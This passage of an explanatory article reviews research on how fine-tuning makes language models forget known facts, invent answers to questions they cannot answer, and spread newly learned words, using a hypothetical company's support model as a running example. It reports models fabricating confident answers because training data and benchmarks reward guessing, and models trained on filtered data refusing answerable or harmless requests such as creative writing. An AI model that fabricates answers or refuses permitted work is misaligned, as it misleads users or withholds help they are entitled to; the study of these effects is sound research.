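The added grid is one column multiplied by one row, which is called a rank-one change. It raises the score of the right answer and lowers the scores of the other answers, especially those the model had favoured.

**The effect on another fact.** The same change acts on every subject, because all of them use the same $W$. For subject $h$ it gives

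$$\Delta W\,k_h=\eta\,(u_a-\bar u)\,(k_j\cdot k_h).$$

Learning a new answer for $j$ also pushes the answer for $h$ towards it, scaled by the overlap of their two keys. A key of length 1 has an overlap of 1 with itself, so $j$ gets the full push. If the two keys don't overlap, the answer for $h$ doesn't change, but if their overlap is close to 1, $h$ gets almost the same push as $j$.

### Milan, Bergadena and some invented vectors

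Suppose there are only two possible answers, with $u_{\text{Italy}}=(1,0)$ and $u_{\text{Greece}}=(0,1)$. The memory stores one fact, that Milan is in Italy, and Milan's key is $(1,0)$. Then

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with a row for each answer. Milan scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece.

Now the model trains on the invented fact that Bergadena is in Greece. Bergadena's key is $(0.8,\,0.6)$, so its overlap with Milan is $0.8\times1+0.6\times0=0.8$. Before the update, Bergadena scores 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, which softmax turns into 69% and 31%. The push is then $u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u=(0,1)-(0.69,\,0.31)=(-0.69,\,0.69)$. With $\eta=1$, which is far larger than a real learning rate but shows the effect in one step,

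$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}-0.69\\0.69\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.55&-0.41\\0.55&0.41\end{pmatrix}.$$

Bergadena now scores 0.11 for Italy and 0.69 for Greece, so the memory has learned the new fact. But Milan's scores have also moved by 0.55, to 0.45 for Italy and 0.55 for Greece. The memory now places Milan in Greece, although no training example mentioned Milan.

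With the identifier "Loc_fcfb46ee" and a key of $(0.1,\,0.995)$, the memory again learns the new fact in one step, but the overlap with Milan is only 0.1. Milan's scores move by about 0.05, to 0.95 and 0.05, and the answer is still Italy.

### Thousands of facts at once

Fine-tuning makes many such updates. Since they favour different answers, they partly cancel, and what remains behaves like random noise. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting as

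$$\Pr[\text{forget } h]\approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right),\qquad S_h=\sum_j (k_j\cdot k_h)^2 .$$

Here $m_h$ is the margin by which the stored answer leads its closest competitor before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and $g$ is a function that falls as its input rises. Forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, greater overlap, a higher learning rate or a smaller margin. Small margins could explain why the MaybeKnown facts were damaged more, since a model that only sometimes gives the right answer probably has a small margin.

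The formula predicts the right order in the graded test, and the researchers use it only for that. It gives wrong predictions when the measured similarities are used as overlaps. For a million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45, $S_h$ is about $1{,}000{,}000\times0.45^2\approx 200{,}000$. For 10,000 name-like places with a similarity of 0.71, it is about 5,000. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the places. The measured similarity may include features that play no part in looking up a country. The derivation also treats the keys as fixed, although measurements inside the model show that they move. The formula explains well why overlap matters, but a company can't use it to predict how many facts it will lose.

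### What this suggests for product names and codenames

Kaplan and colleagues tested places and countries, so any advice about company documents is an inference from their results. If the same mechanism applies there, the riskiest new facts are about subjects with familiar-looking names. Learning about a product whose name is built from common product-name parts would damage facts about real products more than learning about one named with an arbitrary code such as "TH-4471". A project codenamed "Milan" could be worse still, because its key would start out close to the city's, though the surrounding words would partly separate the two.

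Renaming products would not help much with Tarnholt's refund policy, because the overlap comes from the question itself. "How long do I have to return a purifier?" contains no unusual name and closely resembles questions people ask about consumer law and other shops. This fits Dang's finding that learning new birth years mainly damaged known ones, since questions about the same attribute share their wording.

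Tarnholt would also have far fewer facts than these experiments used. The smallest set of name-like places contained 1,000 facts and still lowered scores by several points, but nobody has established what a few dozen would do. Before training, a company with access to the weights could at least compare its own terms with the subjects it wants to protect. If the similarities are high, it could add questions about those subjects to its tests.

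### Training only the attention layers

One remedy is to freeze most of the model, which means excluding it from training. If the feed-forward parts store most of the facts, freezing them should protect those facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with the 1.5-billion-parameter model by training only its attention parts. The model learned the question format and kept 93.1% of the held-out facts, but it learned just 1% of the new ones. When they trained only the feed-forward parts, the model learned 94.1% of the new facts, but its held-out accuracy dropped to 78.2%, almost exactly as in ordinary fine-tuning.

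Freezing seems to work because it stops the model from learning new facts. When the researchers trained smaller pieces of the feed-forward parts, held-out accuracy fell roughly in step with the number of new facts learned. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention parts still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one of the weight tables that make up attention. Freezing, like filtering, therefore suits only a company with no new facts to teach the model.

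### Self-distillation

Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts but penalises it for changing its other predictions along the way. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy as the teacher. They then continued training on known and unknown facts together, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p_y\log\frac{p_y}{q_y}.$$

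$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, and the student is the model in training. The KL divergence is zero when student and teacher give every token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart. The researchers set $\lambda$, the weight on the KL divergence, to 1.

A simplified calculation shows how a model can learn new answers while a penalty ties it to a teacher that lacks them. With $\lambda=1$ and no other adjustments, the student's best compromise on a question is halfway between the training answer and the teacher's probabilities. In the example above, the teacher gives Bergadena a 31% chance of being in Greece and a 69% chance of being in Italy, so the compromise is about 66% for Greece and 34% for Italy. The student now answers "Greece", but training stops raising the probability at that point, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would continue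 towards 100% and disturb similar facts further.

In the experiment, the student model learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Its held-out accuracy was 90.8%, about 2 points below the peak. The larger models ended at about 95%. The movement inside the small model stayed near 5%, even when it trained on name-like places.

The penalty needs to cover only the teacher's most likely answers. Applying it to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but when it was applied to 76 random tokens, the model forgot as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. This fits the associative-memory account, in which a model forgets a fact when a plausible wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.

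Marek and colleagues used the same kind of penalty without a list of known facts. They had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generate text from only the marker that begins a document, then penalised changes to its predictions on that text while they taught it a hardware programming language. With the penalty, its scores on general knowledge tests barely fell. This method would suit an organisation that doesn't know which facts its customers will ask about.

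In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the name for a different method. The teacher is the model with a worked example in its prompt, and the student trains on answers it generates. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it on a test of science questions.

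### Why weight penalties and LoRA do less

A company might instead try to limit how far the weights can move. Kaplan and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, each at its best setting:

| Method | Held-out facts still correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (pulls weights towards zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 penalty (pulls weights towards a saved copy) | 80.9% | 94.9% |
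| EWC (protects weights that seem important for known facts) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

One possible reason, under the associative-memory account, is that the size of an update does not depend on its overlap with stored facts. Limiting the size therefore protects facts that were never at risk as much as those that were. In the worked example, the Bergadena update was only about a third larger than the identifier update, but it changed Milan's scores ten times as much. A stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

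LoRA helped slightly here, but when Marek and colleagues trained a small general model on mathematical text, the model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tried to make LoRA updates less damaging to facts the model had already learned. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another and added a penalty that kept each update's input directions separate from those of earlier updates. Accuracy on earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to establish a benefit.

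The form of the training examples mattered much more. When O'Neill and colleagues taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, the model answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly at the end. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. A separate comparison showed that this difference came from the form of the later facts, not the earlier ones. Repeating one sentence also changes the weights more, which may be part of the reason. Tarnholt could still write many different questions about each policy.

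### A test on ordinary instructions

Most fine-tuning data doesn't resemble lists of places and countries, so Kaplan and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses in which facts appear only in passing. To check that the model still learned to follow instructions, they used a stronger model to compare its responses to 200 instructions with reference responses.

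| Training | Responses preferred to the reference | Held-out facts correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention parts only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Both remedies kept more facts than ordinary fine-tuning, but the forgetting was mild. Ordinary fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below the best score in any run, which is the figure the researchers emphasise, but only 2.6 points below where it started, or about six of the test's 229 factual questions. The differences in preferred responses between the three training methods are also small, given that the base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs.

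All these tests of factual forgetting used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and short questions with a single answer. They don't show how much a far larger model would forget, or what happens to facts in long answers.

### Erased, or only harder to reach

A fact that a model no longer produces may still be in its weights, as Gekhman and colleagues pointed out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to recall facts they have stored. They gave 13 models the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where a fact appears, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it there. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to answer direct questions on roughly a quarter to a third of them. Reasoning helped models built to reason before answering recall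 40% to 65% of the stored facts they otherwise couldn't. Calderon and colleagues did not test facts lost through fine-tuning.

A result from Kaplan and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning can make stored facts harder to retrieve. Training only on well-known facts reduced the small model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from about 16% to under 5%. The training data contained no unknown facts, so new facts can't have displaced old ones. The researchers suspect that the model adapted to easy retrieval and became worse at difficult retrieval.

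O'Neill and colleagues found traces of lost facts, meaning those for which the model failed every question after the twenty rounds of training. The typical lost fact's statement still had 69% of its rise in log probability, although a raised probability doesn't prove that anyone could recover the right answer. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later, so the model may have been giving the newer fact in place of the old one.

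A model can also stop showing a behaviour long before it loses the underlying ability. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but lost the ability to interpret them only after training for many times longer. The study tested grammar, so the result may not hold for facts.

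*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) provides the closest evidence on facts, also using an associative memory. In its version, all keys have a part in common. If the new answers all come from one group, the updates push the output for every subject towards that group, and old answers from outside it score lower than answers inside it. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so they are hidden rather than erased. Changes specific to each fact build up more slowly but do lasting damage.

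In a test on OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, learning random facts about invented people made recall of old facts collapse. Recall then recovered as training continued, although the training data contained no old facts. When the new facts were about real products, recall never recovered by itself. In both cases, subtracting the single strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. Even with the strongest direction removed, recall still declined slowly.

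We don't know which kind of loss Tarnholt would face, but there are two reasons to expect some lasting damage. First, when Kaplan and colleagues trained on name-like places, the representations of real places moved together but also shifted relative to one another, and Palit and colleagues associate the relative shift with erosion. Second, in Palit and colleagues' simple memory, the old facts that eroded steadily were those whose answers came from the same group as the new facts' answers. Return periods fit this pattern, since 14 days and 30 days answer the same kind of question.

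## How fine-tuning teaches a model to answer when it does not know

Tarnholt's model invented a five-year warranty for the Tarnholt Mini, a product no document mentions. Interference can't explain this error as it can the loss of the EU's 14-day withdrawal period, because the model had no fact about the Mini to lose. The model should have said it didn't know, and several researchers argue that fine-tuning makes this response less likely. If every training question comes with a specific answer, including questions the model can't answer, the model learns to produce something that looks like an answer.

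### Schulman's argument

Fine-tuning on correct answers can teach a model to make answers up. John Schulman of OpenAI argued this in a 2023 talk, and Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) sets out the argument in more detail. If the base model has already learned the answer to a training question, training strengthens the link between the question and the stored fact. If it hasn't, the model may just memorise the question and answer. But if it learns anything general from them, it learns to make up a plausible answer. The people who write the examples can't prevent this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

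Goldberg considered memorising a question-answer pair harmless, but Kaplan's results on interference have since contradicted this. The rest of Goldberg's argument also applies in reverse, because training a model to say "I don't know" when it does know the answer teaches it to withhold knowledge.

Readers commenting on the essay raised two objections. The first was that supervised fine-tuned models hallucinated less than the base models in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. The second was that if training changes all the weights, the model can learn the missing fact and does not need to guess. Gekhman's results partly answer the second objection. The model learned unknown facts slowly, so for several epochs training pushed it to give answers it did not yet know.

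Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested the argument with two LLaMA models, of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They asked each model a set of trivia questions, kept its correct answers and replaced its wrong ones with "I don't know". Then they fine-tuned the smaller model on each set of answers separately. The larger model's set contained more answers that the smaller model did not know, and training the smaller model on it led to 125% more wrong answers on average than training it on its own set.

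After five epochs, the model trained on the larger model's answers abstained on 1,569 fewer test questions than the model trained on its own answers. It gave 861 more right answers and 708 more wrong ones, so 55% of the extra answers were right. The model trained on its own answers was right 94% of the time when it answered. Wee and Baghdadi acknowledge that the training data from the larger model also contained fewer "I don't know" labels, so the smaller model may have abstained less only because it saw fewer examples of abstention.

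### The guess a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, separated these two explanations. They also proposed an account of which answer a guessing model will give. When a training question is unfamiliar, nothing in the model's knowledge points to the right answer. The model can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The best "blind guess", as they call it, is

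$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}-\log P(y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the training answer to question $i$, and $P$ has to be the same for every question. The solution is to give each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples.

Suppose Tarnholt trains its model on the warranties of ten products the model has never met. Six have five years and four have two. The best blind guess is 60% for five years and 40% for two, with an average loss of

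$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.4\ln 0.4)\approx 0.67 .$$

If the model kept half its probability on "I don't know", the probabilities of the other two answers would halve and the loss would rise by $\ln 2$ to about 1.37. "I don't know" is never the target answer in these examples, so training removes it. When a customer then asks about the Tarnholt Mini, the model's most likely answer is five years.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one model on data in which the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and another on data in which half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and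 C.

They also trained three models on trivia questions:

- The first saw the correct answer to every question. It gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- The second saw "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar question. It increasingly abstained instead.
- The third saw just as many "I don't know" labels, but scattered at random over familiar and unfamiliar questions. Its rate of abstention did not depend on whether the question was familiar.

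The number of abstentions in the training data does not explain the difference between the second and third models. The labels have to match what the model knows. The experiment used short questions and one fairly small model, and Kang and colleagues note that their account doesn't yet cover questions that are only partly familiar.

Goldberg's own remedy was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from the scores they receive. Made-up answers are usually wrong, so the model should eventually stop giving them. Kang and colleagues found that this depends on the score for abstaining. In both of their versions, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3. When abstaining also cost 3, a guess could never do worse than abstaining, and the model guessed. When abstaining scored 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right had an expected score of

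$$2p-3(1-p)=5p-3,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 60%. That model abstained more as the questions became less familiar.

A second model usually has to score long answers, and it can hallucinate too. Kang and colleagues trained one scoring model on answers from GPT-3.5, which contained correct claims that were unfamiliar to the scoring model. It learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. They trained another on answers from the same base model. The unfamiliar claims in those answers were mostly wrong, so it learned to give such claims low scores. In biographies, the average share of true facts was 47% after supervised fine-tuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with the first scoring model and 64% with the second.

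### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers also choose between models by their test scores, and most tests reward guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$. Abstaining scores 0, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever $p > 0$.

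Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the test's instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above 0 exactly when $p>t$. Take the model that gives a 60% probability to a five-year warranty:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of "five years" | Better choice |
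|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

This part of their argument is about the developers who train general-purpose models, so the model may already have the habit when Tarnholt gets it, and Tarnholt could make it worse. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards abstaining only if the examples include it, and a company that picks the version with the most correct answers on its own test favors guessing over abstaining, as the public tests do.

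Models also fabricate before fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model will produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, their result uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts appearing exactly once in a sample estimates how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but it would predict text badly.

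The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same criticism of existing tests when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining:

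$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions not answered correctly}} .$$

Current models differ widely by this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort. The firm's October 2026 article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

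A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, because the rate doesn't measure how many questions it answers correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a rate of 8% on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, while GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions answered correctly. A model that answers 75% of questions correctly and has a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to about 15% of all questions. One that answers 20% correctly and has a rate of 8% gives wrong answers to only about 6%, but it is of little use for most questions.

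Developers can reduce guessing without losing correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate of guessing fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. These figures describe the models as released, so they don't show whether a model would keep a low rate after fine-tuning on a company's own documents. Kang's results give some reason to doubt that it would, at least if every training example contains an answer.

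### Sounding sure and being sure

People often call made-up answers confident, which can refer to the wording or to the probability the model assigns to the answer. The evidence differs for these two kinds of confidence.

A model's hedging is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but 75.3% of their wrong answers contained no hedge. Of all the answers without a hedge, 40.2% were wrong, so a customer who reads "The warranty is five years" has very little reason to trust it just because it doesn't include "probably".

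A model's probabilities are more informative than the answer it picks. Kang's multiple-choice models spread their probability more widely as questions became less familiar, even though they still picked a letter. If Tarnholt's model behaves like this, asking about the Mini's warranty ten times, with some randomness in the generation, would produce "five years" about six times and "two years" about four times. That disagreement would be a sign that the model is guessing. This check would fail if all ten known products had the same warranty, because the model would then make the same guess every time.

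Further training may make a model's confidence a less reliable signal of whether its answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that overconfidence can also appear before any fine-tuning. They trained a small transformer (44 million parameters) on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, including a birthplace and an employer. The model first learned how common each attribute value was, then made no visible progress for a while, and then began to learn facts about individuals.

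To measure overconfidence, Zucchet and colleagues tested the model on people who were not in the training data. To minimize its average loss on them, the model should give each possible answer its overall frequency. With ten equally common cities, for example, it should give each one 10%, for a loss of $\ln 10\approx2.3$. If it gives 70% to one city and divides the rest equally, that city is wrong nine times out of ten and the average loss rises to about 3.1. Zucchet and colleagues found that the loss on unseen people rose in this way as soon as the model started to learn facts about individuals. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about the people it had learned about.

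This differs from Kang's result, where the model fell back on the overall frequencies. The difference may come from the training data. Kang's fine-tuning set contained unfamiliar questions, which taught the model what to predict when it had no knowledge. In Zucchet's first stage of training, every person in the data appeared repeatedly, so the model wasn't taught what to predict for unfamiliar people.

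There is good evidence that models give specific answers to questions they can't answer, and that their wording rarely shows that they don't know. The evidence that fine-tuning on an organisation's documents makes them more certain is weaker, because none of these four studies measured calibration before and after that kind of training. Tarnholt could measure it by recording, before and after fine-tuning, how often the model's answers to a repeated question agree and how often the agreed answer is right.

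### Training only on claims the model can recall

Replacing an unfamiliar answer with "I don't know" works for short questions. A long training answer usually mixes claims the model knows with claims it doesn't, and the same treatment would throw away both. Becker and colleagues use the term knowledge-aligned fine-tuning for methods that keep the answer but limit its content to what the base model knows. They compared four:

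- **FLAME**, by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), replaces the human-written answer with one written by the base model, if the question calls for factual knowledge.
- **UNIT**, by Wu and colleagues, removes claims that the base model considers improbable.
- **Evidence Rewrite** starts from the base model's own answer and removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.
- **Recall Rewrite** is the method described earlier, which removes claims that the base model can't recall consistently.

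Recall Rewrite removes claims that the base model's own answers contradict, without checking whether the claims are true. One human-written training answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. When asked, the base model gave 27% every time, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, so the program removed the sentence. If too little remained to answer the question, it replaced the whole answer with a refusal, which happened in 302 of 3,467 examples.

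Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on each version and ran the two tests described earlier, one on biographies and one on varied subjects. About half of the subjects in the second test, WildHalu, have no Wikipedia page.

| Training answers | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: supported claims, refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: supported claims, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
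| Unchanged | 76.6% | 8,059, 2 | 36.0% | 5,061, 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882, 6 | 34.0% | 5,066, 6 |
| UNIT | 81.2% | 8,111, 0 | 45.1% | 5,043, 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842, 1 | 42.3% | 3,663, 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157, 55 | 56.2% | 2,561, 252 |

FLAME didn't help when Becker and colleagues tested it, probably because it fine-tunes the base model on that model's own answers, which contain errors. They reproduced only the supervised stage, though, and the full method adds a stage that trains on preferred and rejected answers.

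Recall Rewrite produced the highest share of supported claims. Based on the percentages, it cut unsupported claims on WildHalu from about 2,460 to 1,160, but it also cut supported claims by 1,900. UNIT removed only about 580 unsupported claims but lost no supported ones. It might be the better choice for a company whose customers mostly ask about well-known subjects. On biographies, where most of the original claims were unsupported, Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 unsupported claims and 2,500 supported ones.

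Becker and colleagues also report FActScore, the average share of supported claims per answer, which counts a refusal as fully supported. Recall Rewrite raised the score on biographies from 34.1% to 76.4%, but it refused 252 of the 500 requests. Those refusals account for about 50 of the 76.4 points, and the 248 biographies it wrote averaged about 52%.

Examples of refusal have little effect if the other training examples teach the model to answer without knowing. In the earlier experiment that varied the share of known claims, all three training sets contained exactly 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers, but only the model trained entirely on known claims refused many biographies. The 302 refusals alone therefore don't explain why the model refused so much more often. Kang's third trivia model showed a similar pattern.

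The refusals in the training data also matter. In a separate test, Becker and colleagues cut them from 302 to 100 and kept the same filter. The model then refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. The full effect therefore seems to require both the filtered examples and the refusals.

Another test, closer to the Tarnholt Mini, mixes answerable questions with questions about plausible things that do not exist. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused 43.9% of the questions about invented things. With Recall Rewrite, it refused 66.3%. But it also refused more questions it should have answered, so the share of refusals that were justified fell from 79.0% to 71.4%. On a test of following instructions, the model refused 30 of 541 requests, mostly for creative writing, where factual errors were not a risk.

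Recall Rewrite also worked with OLMo 3 7B, raising the share of supported claims on WildHalu from 77.9% to 82.7%. OLMo's developers released a version of the model from after each stage of their own training, and comparing these versions gives some support to Goldberg's case for reinforcement learning. The supervised version refused to write 9 biographies, the version trained on preferred and rejected answers refused 200, and the final version, after reinforcement learning, refused 229. The share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 45.7% and then 51.8%. Most of the extra refusals appeared before reinforcement learning, so a model can learn to refuse more often without training on scored answers.

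### Guessing and forgetting in the same model

The behavioural account doesn't explain factual forgetting very well. Kaplan's experiment with random identifiers found no general habit of guessing on questions whose answers the model had known. But the model had a stored answer to all of those questions, so the result doesn't show what it would do with a question whose answer it had never known.

Gekhman's experiment with "I don't know" labels suggests that the two problems also develop at different times. The labels cut wrong answers by more than half at early stopping, before the model had learned many unknown facts. Most of the forgetting came later, as the model learned those facts. Stopping early would therefore help Tarnholt's model remember the 14-day period, but probably wouldn't keep it from inventing a warranty.

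Before fine-tuning, Zucchet's small model was overconfident about people who were not in its training data. When it was fine-tuned on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, while it had still learned very little about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the model recover some of the lost facts but did not prevent the early drop. Fine-tuning on a subset of the old people caused no such damage.

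The forgetting seems to come from the feed-forward layers, as it did in the work of Kaplan and colleagues. Attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, and Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the main results in a simple network with no attention. This doesn't fit easily with Dang's finding that training on new facts reduced attention to people's names, although the models and training data differed.

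A remedy for forgetting may do nothing to stop a model from answering when it does not know. Self-distillation preserved most of the known facts in Kaplan's experiment, but the teacher had been trained only on questions that had answers. There is no obvious reason why a student that stays close to such a teacher would start abstaining. Filtering and "I don't know" labels encourage abstention, but they remove the new facts that Tarnholt wants to teach.

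That conflict is hard to avoid because each new policy adds an unfamiliar question with a specific answer, the kind of example that teaches a model to guess. Tarnholt could add questions about products that don't exist, with "I don't know" as the answer. Kang's results suggest that this would work only if the model can tell those questions apart from the ones about real products it is still learning. Otherwise, it may also abstain on products it has just learned about. To check, Tarnholt would need to ask about both its real products and other invented ones, and count how often the model abstains on each.

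## How newly learned material spreads to unrelated questions

In priming, a model's wrong answer comes from its new training material. When Tarnholt's model gave Ostrell's refund period as 30 days, it was repeating Tarnholt's own refund period. A model that was only guessing could have picked any common return period.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* by teaching models one text at a time. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts, 110 for each of twelve keywords (three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods). The texts for each keyword ranged from true facts to scrambled words. During a model's ordinary training, the researchers replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches with the same text. They repeated this separately for every text, using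 models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families.

One of the texts was about hurricanes and ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water, which it described as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The new word often replaced an answer to which the model had previously assigned a high probability, such as grey for sand.

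### The priming score

To measure the spread, the researchers wrote sentence openings on the same theme as the keyword but unrelated to the text. The priming score is the average ratio of the keyword's probability after training to its probability before:

$$S_{\text{prime}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w\mid c_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(w\mid c_j)}$$

Here $w$ is the keyword and $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are the openings. With three openings and some invented probabilities for "vermilion":

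| Opening | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour of sand is | 0.001% | 0.2% | 200 |
| The colour of polluted water is | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| The colour of human skin is | 0.02% | 0.6% | 30 |

The priming score is (200 + 100 + 30) / 3 = 110, but in this example the model would still generate "vermilion" at most about once in a hundred tries. A score can be high because the word was extremely unlikely to begin with. Sun and colleagues therefore also generated continuations and counted how often the keyword appeared, and the count rose along with the keyword's probability.

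The memorisation score measures learning in the same way. It is the ratio for the keyword after the text's own opening, so it is high if the model has learned to finish the original text.

### Surprising words spread the most

The researchers compared eight measurements they could make before training, including the length of the text and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model already gave to the keyword at its place in the text. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, but very little when it was higher. The pattern held in all three model families, and in both instruction fine-tuning and continued pre-training.

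A likely explanation is that the model has to change more to learn a surprising word. Using the softmax function from earlier, and holding the competing scores fixed, a word's score has to rise by about 13.7 to take its probability from 0.001% to 90%, but by only 4.4 if it starts at 10%. The larger change might affect more of the model's other answers.

Sun and colleagues tested this idea and found that it held only in PaLM 2, where priming and memorisation rose together during the first five training steps. The two did not rise together in Gemma or Llama. The researchers say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

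It doesn't take much exposure. When a text appeared only once in every 20 batches, three appearances were enough to produce the pattern. Priming does have limits, though. A text about a colour affected sentences about other colours much more than sentences about countries or jobs. The link between surprise and priming was also much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt and left the weights alone. (A model can still misapply a rule in its prompt, but that needs no training and is a separate problem.)

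### Ordinary words in company documents

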